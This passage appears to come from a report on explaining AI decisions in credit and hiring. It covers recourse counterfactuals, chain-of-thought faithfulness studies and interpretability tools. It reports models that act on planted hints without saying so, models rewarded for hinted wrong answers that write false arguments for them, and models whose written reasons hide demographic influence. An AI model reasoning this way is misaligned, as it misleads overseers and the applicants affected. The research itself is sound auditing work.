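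The advice also depends on which model the lender chose. Lenders can often train many models that are about equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, compared 24 linear models on the German Credit data, using applicants whom at least half of the models rejected. He limited the size of the changes to a budget of 2, which lets one input move by two standard deviations or several inputs move by less. For a single model, a change that would lead to approval existed 92.5% of the time on average, but only 57.2% of applicants had one change that would lead to approval under all 24 models. With a budget of 5, Jabbari's method found such a change for 99.7% of applicants.

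Nearest counterfactuals are especially fragile because they barely cross the approval threshold. In another of Jabbari's tests on the same data, the smallest change that got approval from all 12 neural networks was within budget for 94% of applicants. None of those changes got approval from all of another 50 networks.

### Advice that expires

Ana may need a year to pay off her debt. Suppose the cutoff is 590 when she starts, and the lender raises it back to 620 before she reapplies. She will be rejected with a score of 600, even though she followed the advice exactly.

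Retraining a model can have the same effect. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) generated counterfactuals for neural networks and tested them on changed versions of those networks, including some retrained on slightly different data. None of the eight kinds of change they tried altered more than 5% of predictions on average. Yet on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit, only 52.1% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method still led to the desired prediction after the networks changed.

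The most robust methods kept 99–100% of their counterfactuals working on HELOC, but required changes more than twice as large. Another method kept 94.7% working with smaller changes than Wachter and colleagues' method required, although it kept only 58.5% working on a breast cancer dataset. A lender would need to test the methods on its own data and its own kind of update.

*Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) adds that robust methods are designed for a single limited change to the model, while some models change repeatedly. It proposes repairing old counterfactuals as the model changes. Applicants would then learn that the advice had changed, though perhaps after they had already followed part of it.

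Advice can also stop working if many people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose model has learned to invite software engineers with either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A rejected applicant might therefore be told that more GitHub activity would help. But if many people use tools that generate activity automatically, the activity stops indicating skill, and the next version of the model gives it no weight. A master's degree teaches people something, so it will probably keep counting in an applicant's favor. König and colleagues recommend advising people only on changes that make them better qualified, which also seems better for the employer.

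Wachter and colleagues, as reported by Barocas and colleagues, propose that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that anyone who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. This would protect Ana if the lender raised its cutoff. It would also give lenders a good reason to choose their recommendations carefully, since a lender that recommended something easy to fake would have to lend to everyone who faked it. A promise that expires might be a reasonable compromise, if the applicant has enough time to act.

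### Ranges instead of single values

Most counterfactuals give a single value for each input. An *interval counterfactual* gives a range, which might show people more of how the model behaves. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues tested this in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (2026) with 236 people recruited online, who estimated Dutch house prices with the help of a model. A control group got no explanation, and three other groups got SHAP feature importance scores, single-value counterfactuals and interval counterfactuals, respectively. The counterfactuals showed what would lower the predicted price by €50,000.

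In the first 20 trials, participants saw the house, the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. The interval group made smaller errors than the control group, by about 0.16 on a standardised scale (p < 0.05). The improvements for single-value counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and feature importance (p = 0.163) were not significant. The three types of explanation also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the result doesn't support the paper's claim that intervals are clearly superior.

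The next 20 trials tested understanding more directly. Participants saw each house without the prediction or explanation and estimated both its true price and what the model would predict. The groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. The interval group may have done better earlier because it followed the model's predictions more closely, which would have helped since the model was fairly accurate.

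In the final 30 trials, participants chose whether to rely on the model or their own estimate. The interval group chose the model more often than the control group (p < 0.01), but only when they could see all ten facts about the house. When the researchers hid three of those facts, no group differed significantly from the control group. Röber and colleagues treat greater reliance as a sign of trust, but they did not vary the model's accuracy, so the experiment can't show whether people would also have trusted a bad model more.

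### Asking a language model about its own decisions

A recruiter who uses a language model could ask it what a rejected candidate would have needed. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven language models could answer such questions correctly. They used three small tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns over $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every input and find the smallest edit that would change a given prediction. They then asked the model to edit an input so that its prediction would change, and tested the edited version in a fresh conversation.

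When the researchers asked for any counterfactual, the models produced a working one 97.14% of the time, on average, in the income task. But the changes were often much larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest house the task allowed, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Across all three tasks, only 2.89% of answers were the nearest counterfactual. Hearing that a candidate would have made the shortlist with every listed qualification would tell a recruiter little about which qualifications mattered.

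When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, success in the income task fell to 36.30% because the models tended to change too little. A candidate who followed such advice would often get the same decision again. The share of answers that gave exactly the smallest change rose to 14.9% across the tasks, but no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Inconsistent predictions don't explain most of these failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed counterfactuals failed under every wording. Measuring distance wasn't the main obstacle either, since the reasoning models did that almost perfectly. The researchers read 30 samples of one model's written reasoning and found no explicit attempt to predict its own behaviour. Telling the model to make such predictions raised its success rate on house prices only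 from 21.44% to 23.34%.

The models in the study are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better. But Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success, so an operator can't assume that a newer model has solved the problem. The operator can check a proposed counterfactual by running the selector on the edited application, a form of paired-input test. This takes one extra run if the selector gives consistent answers and several if it doesn't. Checking that no smaller change would have worked is much harder, because a real CV has far more than 2,000 possible versions.

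## Whether a language model's written reasons state what drove its decision

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, either because a user asked for it or because their developer trained them to do it every time. (Models trained this way are called *reasoning models*.) This written reasoning is probably the easiest explanation for an operator to get, because it comes with every decision and is already in plain English. But a model generates it word by word, like any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that it includes the factors that affected the decision. A model might write only that an applicant for an accounting job lacks audit experience, when her address also counted against her.

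### Planting a hint

Researchers can test this by adding a factor that may change the model's answer. In a *hint test*, they ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

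Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023. The planted feature changed the answer without appearing in the written steps. As the forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, this result shows that the question can affect the answer by a route other than those steps.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, ran the test on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, mentioned it 39% of the time. Some hints were presented as answers the model had gained unauthorized access to, and for these the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that included it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

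Anthropic then trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, hoping it would rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. The share of cases in which it mentioned them rose at first, then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, the company rewarded models for picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often wrote a false argument for the wrong answer instead.

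Job application files can also contain hints, such as a note that the hiring manager already likes a candidate. A language model could base its decision on that note but justify it with a page about the candidate's leadership skills.

### Different judges, different results

The 2025 figures have not replicated well. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Across the models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of hint-driven answers. R1's share was 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and DeepSeek may have updated R1 between the two tests.

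A faithfulness score also means little without a description of the judge that decided whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, which is usually another language model. Young judged the same 10,276 cases in two ways. The acknowledgment rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and 82.6% when a keyword search was used, with three other models voting on the unclear cases. For hints about a professor's opinion, the rates were 53.9% and 97.3%. Much of that gap presumably comes from reasoning that mentions the professor without clearly relying on them.

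A larger replication in 2026, on thirty models, couldn't reproduce the R1 results either. R1 followed incorrect hints much less often than Anthropic had reported, and its reasoning looked much more faithful. But when the replicators changed the judge model from Claude Opus 4.8 to the much older Claude 3 Opus, R1's faithfulness score fell close to the published one. Nobody has correct labels for these cases, so it isn't clear which judge model is more accurate.

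The replication found that all thirty models still followed some hints. Anthropic had written that its newer models used such hints much less, and in some settings hardly at all, which would leave the test with little to measure. The models in the replication followed correct hints more often than incorrect ones, but were less likely to acknowledge the correct ones. The median gap in faithfulness between the two kinds of hint was about 34 percentage points, or 19 after the replication excluded questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint.

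One possible explanation is that a correct hint leads the model to an answer it can support with a good argument, and the model then gives that argument instead of mentioning the hint. If so, selection decisions are prone to this problem, because a typical CV offers respectable arguments both for and against an interview, and the model can usually find another reason to give.

### What a reviewer gets to see

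For the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models in the replication, the developers supply only a summary of the reasoning. When a summary leaves out a hint, the original reasoning may have included it, and an operator can't check.

A recruiter who sees only a model's final answer may learn even less about what influenced it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words separately in the reasoning and in the final answer. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, they appeared in the reasoning 93% of the time and in none of its 819 answers. The word lists are crude (they include "source" and "consistent"), so the exact figures should carry little weight. Still, an operator that keeps only the final answers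 is probably discarding the more informative text.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue against treating written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. If a model writes that an applicant's debt is too high and then rejects the loan, the written reason alone does not establish that debt drove the decision. The paper sets four conditions for such reasoning to be faithful.

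- The step must be *causally relevant*. If the text said that the debt was low, the decision should be different.
- The decision must *causally depend* on the reasoning. A model that had in effect settled on rejection before writing a word would fail this condition.
- The reasoning must be *complete*, in that it names every critical factor.
- It must be *sound*, meaning that it follows proper standards such as logical correctness.

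The paper describes soundness as not strictly required, but then includes it among four jointly necessary conditions. It seems better to drop the soundness requirement. If a selector reasons badly, a faithful account of its reasoning will contain the mistakes, and an auditor would want to see them.

Barez and colleagues describe cases in which a model writes that the long side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in a later step without mentioning the change. Some of the calculation must have happened outside the text. They think this happens partly because a language model runs many calculations in parallel, while its text can present only one line of reasoning at a time. They also used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers about chain of thought. They estimate that 21.7% make central claims that depend on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. In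 law and finance, 3 of the 13 papers made such claims.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones. Any short account of a huge calculation has to leave things out. They ran hint tests on three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the reasoning failed. They then applied other tests to the failures. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the text contributed to the answer even though it never mentioned the hint. In one setting, the answer changed for 60% of the failures.

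Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each model's reasoning 128 times per question and estimated how often at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. For the professor hint, the estimate with 16 samples was almost 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference when the hint was a line of metadata or a black square next to an option. They take the rise for the professor hint as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness.

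That may be right about how models work, but it doesn't help an applicant much. If a factor appears in one explanation out of ten, there is about an 81% chance that at least one of 16 explanations will include it (1 − 0.9¹⁶), but the applicant gets only one. If that explanation leaves out the factor that changed the decision, it is unfaithful in the sense that matters here, however well the rest describes the model's reasoning. The reply does show that a failed hint test isn't a reason to reject the whole explanation.

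### Finding factors that nobody planted

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that already affect language models' decisions in hiring, lending and admissions but don't appear in their written reasons. The paper calls such a factor an *unverbalized bias*. "Bias" here means a systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

Their definition has two parts. Take a factor, such as a formal writing style, and make two versions of each application, one with more of it and one with less. The factor is an unverbalized bias if:

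1. switching between the versions changes decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, and
2. among the pairs where the decision changed, the model's reasoning cites the factor as a justification no more than 30% of the time.

A model cites a factor only if it gives the factor as a reason for its decision, so copying out "fluent in Spanish" while summarizing a CV doesn't count.

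The first part is a paired-input test. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 pairs of CVs through the model, and the CVs in each pair differ only in whether the candidate's name is typically male or female. In 60 pairs the model accepts only the woman, and in 25 it accepts only the man. In the other 915 it makes the same decision on both CVs. The net effect is (60 − 25) / 1,000, or 3.5 percentage points in favour of women.

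A language model can give different answers to identical inputs, so some of those 85 changes would have happened anyway. But if the name made no difference, chance should push decisions each way about equally often. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even, using only the pairs that changed:

(60 − 25)² / (60 + 25) = 1,225 / 85 ≈ 14.4

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 14.4 about 0.015% of the time. An employer that tested 100 factors should expect about five false alarms at the 5% level, so it needs a stricter cutoff. The usual correction divides 5% by the number of factors, which gives a cutoff of 0.05% here, and 0.015% is still well below that.

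### How the search works

The hard part is knowing which factors to test. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this, along with nearly everything else.

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar ones and picks three from each group.
2. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests factors that might sway a decision. It doesn't see any decisions.
3. A second model writes the two versions of each application for each factor.
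4. A third model checks samples of these pairs and discards any factor whose versions too often differ in other ways that could matter.
5. The selector under test decides on some of the original applications. If its reasoning cites a factor in more than 30% of them, the software drops that factor, since the model is open about it.
6. The selector decides on the paired versions, starting with 20 applications per group and doubling the number at each stage. The software drops any factor that the reasoning cites in more than 30% of the changed pairs. It also stops early when a result is already clear or has almost no chance of becoming significant.

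The check in step 4 removed 42% of the factors. It removed CV length, for example, because the longer versions also listed more achievements, which an employer can reasonably prefer. Without this check, the search would have wrongly flagged sensible decisions as hidden biases.

The 30% threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but the exact number doesn't matter much because models usually cite a factor either most of the time or almost never. Only 8.2% of the factors that changed any decisions were cited between 20% and 40% of the time.

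The threshold can also lead the pipeline to call a factor unverbalized when the reasoning cites it every time it changes the decision. In the employer's test above, if chance accounts for 25 changes in each direction, the name was responsible for only 35 of the 85. Reasoning that cited the name in exactly those 35 cases would do so 41% of the time and pass. If the split were 215 to 140, the result would also be highly significant, but reasoning that cited the name in every case where it changed the decision would do so only 21% of the time (75 out of 355) and fail. This probably doesn't explain most of the findings, because the rates in the six examples that the paper describes in detail range from 1.0% to 12.4%.

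### What seven models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models and found that each had at least one bias that its written reasons did not mention. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-4.1 and three from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3). The hiring data contained 1,336 pairs of CVs and job descriptions. The 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications were synthetic.

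| Task | Favoured by the model | Models affected | Size of shift (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Names or affiliations associated with Black candidates | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religions | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Good English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
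| Loans | Formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. In the best-known field experiment on human employers, by contrast, CVs with white-sounding names got far more callbacks. The researchers guess that the models' safety training may have overcorrected for that sort of discrimination, but they could not compare models before and after the training.

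In one pair of loan applications given to Claude Sonnet 4, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude rejected one application, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason.

Another pair concerned a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude wrote that the income was "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. A loan officer reading either response alone would have found it reasonable.

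Neither pair proves anything by itself, because the researchers ran each version only once, with settings that let the model's answers vary. The decision could have changed even if the applications had been identical. Across 2,500 pairs, though, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

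The written reasons did include most of the factors that mattered. On the loan task, 99 factors had a significant effect on QwQ-32B's decisions, and its reasoning cited 96 of them often enough to cross the threshold. Some cited factors also had much larger effects than the hidden ones, which shifted decisions by an average of 3.4 points. In hiring, living near the job raised acceptance by 20 points and a statement about taking online courses raised it by 18. The models cited both factors in every changed pair that the researchers checked.

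So the reasoning is a fairly good guide to the main things a selector looks for, but it is much less reliable for smaller influences, including most of those that discrimination law covers. A shift of 3.4 percentage points changes about 34 decisions in every 1,000, which a reviewer reading the files one at a time is unlikely to notice.

An operator also can't assume that a model's reasoning will mention a factor in one task because it did in another, even when the factor affects both decisions. In a follow-up test, good English raised acceptance in hiring by 21.5 points, and the reasoning cited it in 79% of cases. In loan decisions, good English had a smaller effect, and the reasoning hardly ever mentioned it.

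### Grok's comments on race

Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographics far more than the other models. On the original university applications, its reasoning openly cited an applicant's apparent racial minority status 67.5% of the time, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It guessed applicants' ethnicity from their names and wrote that one woman's likely background "adds diversity value", although the instructions had never mentioned diversity.

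As a result, the search found no unverbalized biases for Grok in admissions. This doesn't show whether race affected its decisions, because the filter in step 5 removed that factor before anyone measured its effect.

In loan decisions, Grok sometimes wrote that demographics were "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The definition counts a dismissal like this as citing the factor. That seems too generous, because a reader would conclude that demographics had played no part. If they did play a part, dismissing them would be more misleading than not mentioning them.

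### How reliable the search is

Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the search can find known biases by planting some in Gemma 3 27B. They instructed the model to favour or disfavour each of 20 factors, either secretly or openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases, always in the right direction, and correctly left out all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the model that checks for citations wrongly classified ordinary financial reasoning as an admission of bias.

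This is encouraging, but the planted biases were much stronger than the natural ones. The secret instructions were to always approve one group and always reject the other. A search that can find an absolute rule might still miss a shift of two or three points. When the researchers repeated the loan test five times on one model, the search found a gender bias every time but a bias towards ethnic minorities only twice. It never found opposite biases in different runs.

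The effects are also uncertain. A third of the 52 reported biases have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. These intervals are probably too wide, because they come from a method designed for unpaired samples. The paired tests are therefore the better guide to whether an effect exists, but its size remains quite uncertain.

Some pairs may also differ in more than the intended factor. For example, a woman's name could interact with the occupations listed on a CV. The hiring task covered only a software engineering job, so the preference for women might not extend to nursing. The search tests only factors that a language model suggests, so an operator worried about a specific factor, such as a gap in employment after illness, should add it to the list.

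Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve the problem. QwQ-32B and an ordinary model built from the same base each had three unverbalized biases on the loan task, and each cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected its decisions. Other researchers had found that reasoning models acknowledge planted hints far more often than ordinary ones. A hint is a separate remark in the prompt, which may make it easier to report than a preference learned in training.

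### When the task requires written reasoning

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues for a more hopeful view. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A model may not need a scratchpad to take a hint, but it does need one to keep track of a long calculation or plan, and what it writes for that purpose is likely to be informative. METR's experiments suggest that the text might contain enough for developers to monitor their models in practice.

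A reply to Anthropic's 2025 results, on the forum page *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, similarly argues that using a hint takes so little thought that a model can do it without writing anything down. A model's failure to mention a hint is therefore little evidence of what it would leave out on tasks too hard to do without written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning.

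Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's written reasoning controls its answer. They took reasoning that had led a model to a correct answer, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model still got the right answer, the corrupted step hadn't controlled the outcome.

On school maths problems, which Gemma 2 9B normally got right 86.5% of the time, the corruption led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases. On harder reasoning problems, which it normally got right 57.9% of the time, the corruption led to a wrong answer in 40.9% of cases. Part of that difference could reflect the model's lower accuracy on hard problems. But the wrong continuations also reused more of the planted wording than the right ones did, which suggests that the model was following the text. Which problems are hard depends on the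 model, so as models improve, they should be able to do more tasks without relying on what they write.

Selection looks like an easy task in this sense. A yes or no on a two-page CV doesn't require a long chain of deductions, and a capable model could evaluate the candidate before it writes anything. The written reasons may still influence the decision. Karvonen and Marks, who supplied the CVs for *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found that candidates' demographics shifted decisions less when models reasoned in writing first. But the shifts didn't disappear, and the reasoning rarely cited demographics.

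A model may have to do some calculations to reach a selection decision, such as adding up years of experience across several jobs or working out a debt ratio from a list of payments. Those steps are likely to affect the result, and a reviewer can check them against the application. The model's written reasons are less reliable as evidence of what drove the decision when it then judges whether the ratio is too high or the experience is sufficient. In the paired loan applications, Claude had the same ratio both times and wrote a plausible case for each decision.

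An operator can reduce that weakness by leaving less of the weighing to the model. The model could extract the facts, and a fixed formula, like the example lender's, could turn them into a score. A reviewer could then trace how the extracted facts led to the decision. For any judgment that stays with the model, such as whether an essay shows initiative, a reviewer will learn more from running paired inputs than from reading the model's reasons.

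## Looking inside the model

Paired inputs can reveal a bias that is missing from the model's stated reasoning, but they don't show how the bias arises inside the model. Some researchers study the model's internal computation to find out.

### Activations and concept directions

When a language model processes a CV, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of numbers, then recalculates that list in a series of steps called *layers*. These numbers are the model's *activations*. A single number rarely corresponds to a single concept, but a pattern across many numbers can. Just as two numbers mark a point on a flat map, several thousand mark a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. A concept may correspond to a *direction* in that space. For example, activations for text about women may tend to lie further along a particular direction than activations for text about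 men.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used such directions to reduce the influence of race and gender on hiring decisions. For race, the method works like this:

1. Give the model short synthetic texts about Black and white people, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number in the result by its standard deviation (how much it typically varies), and rescale the list to length 1. This is the direction, u.
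3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a real application, shift every activation to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation and v′ is the edited one. Multiplying each number in v by the matching number in u and adding the results gives v·u, which measures how far v lies along the direction u. The researchers made the shift in every layer and at every word, for race and gender together.

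Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (8, 7) for white people and (2, 3) for Black people. The difference is (6, 4). If the standard deviations are 2 and 1, dividing by them gives (3, 4), and shrinking that to length 1 gives u = (0.6, 0.8). The white average lies 10.4 along u and the Black average lies 3.6 along it, so the midpoint is 7.

| Application | Activation | Distance along u | After the edit |
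|---|---|---|---|
| CV with a typically white name | (8, 9) | 12 | (5, 5) |
| Same CV with a typically Black name | (2, 1) | 2 | (5, 5) |
| Different CV with a typically Black name | (6, −2) | 2 | (9, 2) |

The edit makes the first two activations identical, so later steps process them the same way. The third stays distinct because the edit changes only the position along u. In a real model, a name also affects activations in ways that u doesn't capture, so some of its influence can remain after the edit.

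### The edit in hiring tests

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. With little other context, this instruction kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero.

The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap in favour of Black candidates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. Gaps reached 12 points across the tests and always favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's description made little difference. Asking commercial models for a brief reason before each answer eliminated the racial gap, but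 the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

The researchers examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's demographics, and found no mention of race or gender in its written reasoning. In one case, it read the same CV under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times it noted that the CV's format could be more polished. It accepted Williams "despite some format issues" and rejected Baker partly for an "outdated resume format".

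Removing names from CVs wouldn't solve the problem. When the researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. Differences in prestige could also affect this gap, but the edit shrank it using a direction derived from texts that signalled race in other ways, which is fairly good evidence that the models were inferring race.

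The edit usually brought gaps below 1 percentage point, and always below 2.5, in the four open-weight models the researchers tried it on. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than half a point in two of the models, by 1.1 points in Gemma-3 27B and by 3.7 points in Gemma-3 12B.

A less obvious drawback was that the edit raised Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0% in the realistic tests. Correcting bias can explain only part of this rise, though Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes primarily to it. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the disfavoured group to the other group's level would raise the overall rate by only 6 points. The edit seems to have made the model more lenient towards everyone, so an employer would have to check again how strict the model is after applying it.

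This also makes the edit a poor way to explain an individual decision. If a rejected candidate passes after the edit, the reason could be race, gender or the general leniency. A related problem is that a direction can change decisions even if the model doesn't normally use it. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found that pushing activations against a direction for expertise cut Llama-3-8B's hiring rate from 95.3% to 41.2%, yet the model's ordinary decisions seemed to rely on other attributes.

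The tests covered only IT jobs, without detailed job descriptions, and compared only Black with white candidates and men with women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models given the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others. A comparison of ten models before and after this training showed that it amplified all three effects. In one of them, Olmo-3-32B, the training shifted the final layer towards hiring women and Black candidates and slightly away from hiring disabled ones. An edit that targets only race and gender might well leave the disability penalty in place.

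The direction of bias can also change between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's models favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026. An operator would therefore need to repeat the tests whenever its vendor changes models.

### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* traces some of the intermediate steps between one prompt and one output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues built these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. The substitute consists of 30 million *features*, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For each prompt, software estimated which features influenced which others and discarded the weak links. The researchers then labelled the remaining features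 and grouped related ones by hand. They checked the result by suppressing or swapping groups of features in the original model.

For example, when Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas led to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, Claude answered Sacramento.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. Another works out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together the paths give 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers think this happens because a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to do them through a separate process. If so,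 a selector's account of how it weighed a CV could easily copy how recruiters describe their own reasoning.

Graphs would be hard to use for selection, though. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say even these successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A graph also doesn't explain the model's *attention*, which determines what information moves from one word's position to another's. It might show that information from a candidate's name reached the answer, but not why the model used the name.

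The researchers found it harder to trace judgments than arithmetic. In one medical example, Claude suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain. The researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether Claude had considered how well that question would distinguish between the possible diagnoses. If a selection model's explanation described weighing a candidate's leadership against a lack of experience, a reviewer would similarly have to ask whether the model had done so.

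The software for exploring graphs also takes time to learn, and an operator would need a new graph for every applicant. Most of the published examples involve a sentence or a short paragraph, while a CV can run to several pages. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) makes longer inputs more manageable by averaging over a whole turn of a conversation. In a test with 12 paragraphs of instructions, its graphs gave more weight to the relevant paragraph for each of eight questions. However, each question was designed to depend on one paragraph, and a hiring decision may depend on many parts of a CV.

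### Turning activations into words

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced *natural language autoencoders*, which describe a model's activations in ordinary text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to turn an activation into a description, and the other learns to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

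The reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations. This figure measures how well a snapshot of one layer can be rebuilt from its text description, not how much of a decision the text explains. But the descriptions can reveal things the model hasn't written, such as a user's gender or occupation that it could infer from context. An auditor might use them to look for signs that a selector had guessed an applicant's ethnicity from an anonymous CV.

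The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. These checks covered claims about the input, which are much easier to verify than claims about the model's reasoning because anyone can compare them with the original text.

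A good reconstruction doesn't show that every sentence in the description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation while being wrong about what the activation does. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced individual claims with false ones. For one publicly released autoencoder, this made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of specific claims, though the test isn't very sensitive and the actual share is probably higher.

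Newer versions make fewer mistakes of this kind. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the training objective and curbed the growth of false claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by rewarding accurate ones near the end of training. But their improved autoencoder was no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

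Rejected applicants usually want to know whether changing a detail in their application would have changed the decision. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of question more broadly in *Would this change your answer?*. They gave an AI agent a conversation with a language model and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools for reading the model's activations, including natural language autoencoders. None of the tools improved the agents' predictions. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change behaviour.

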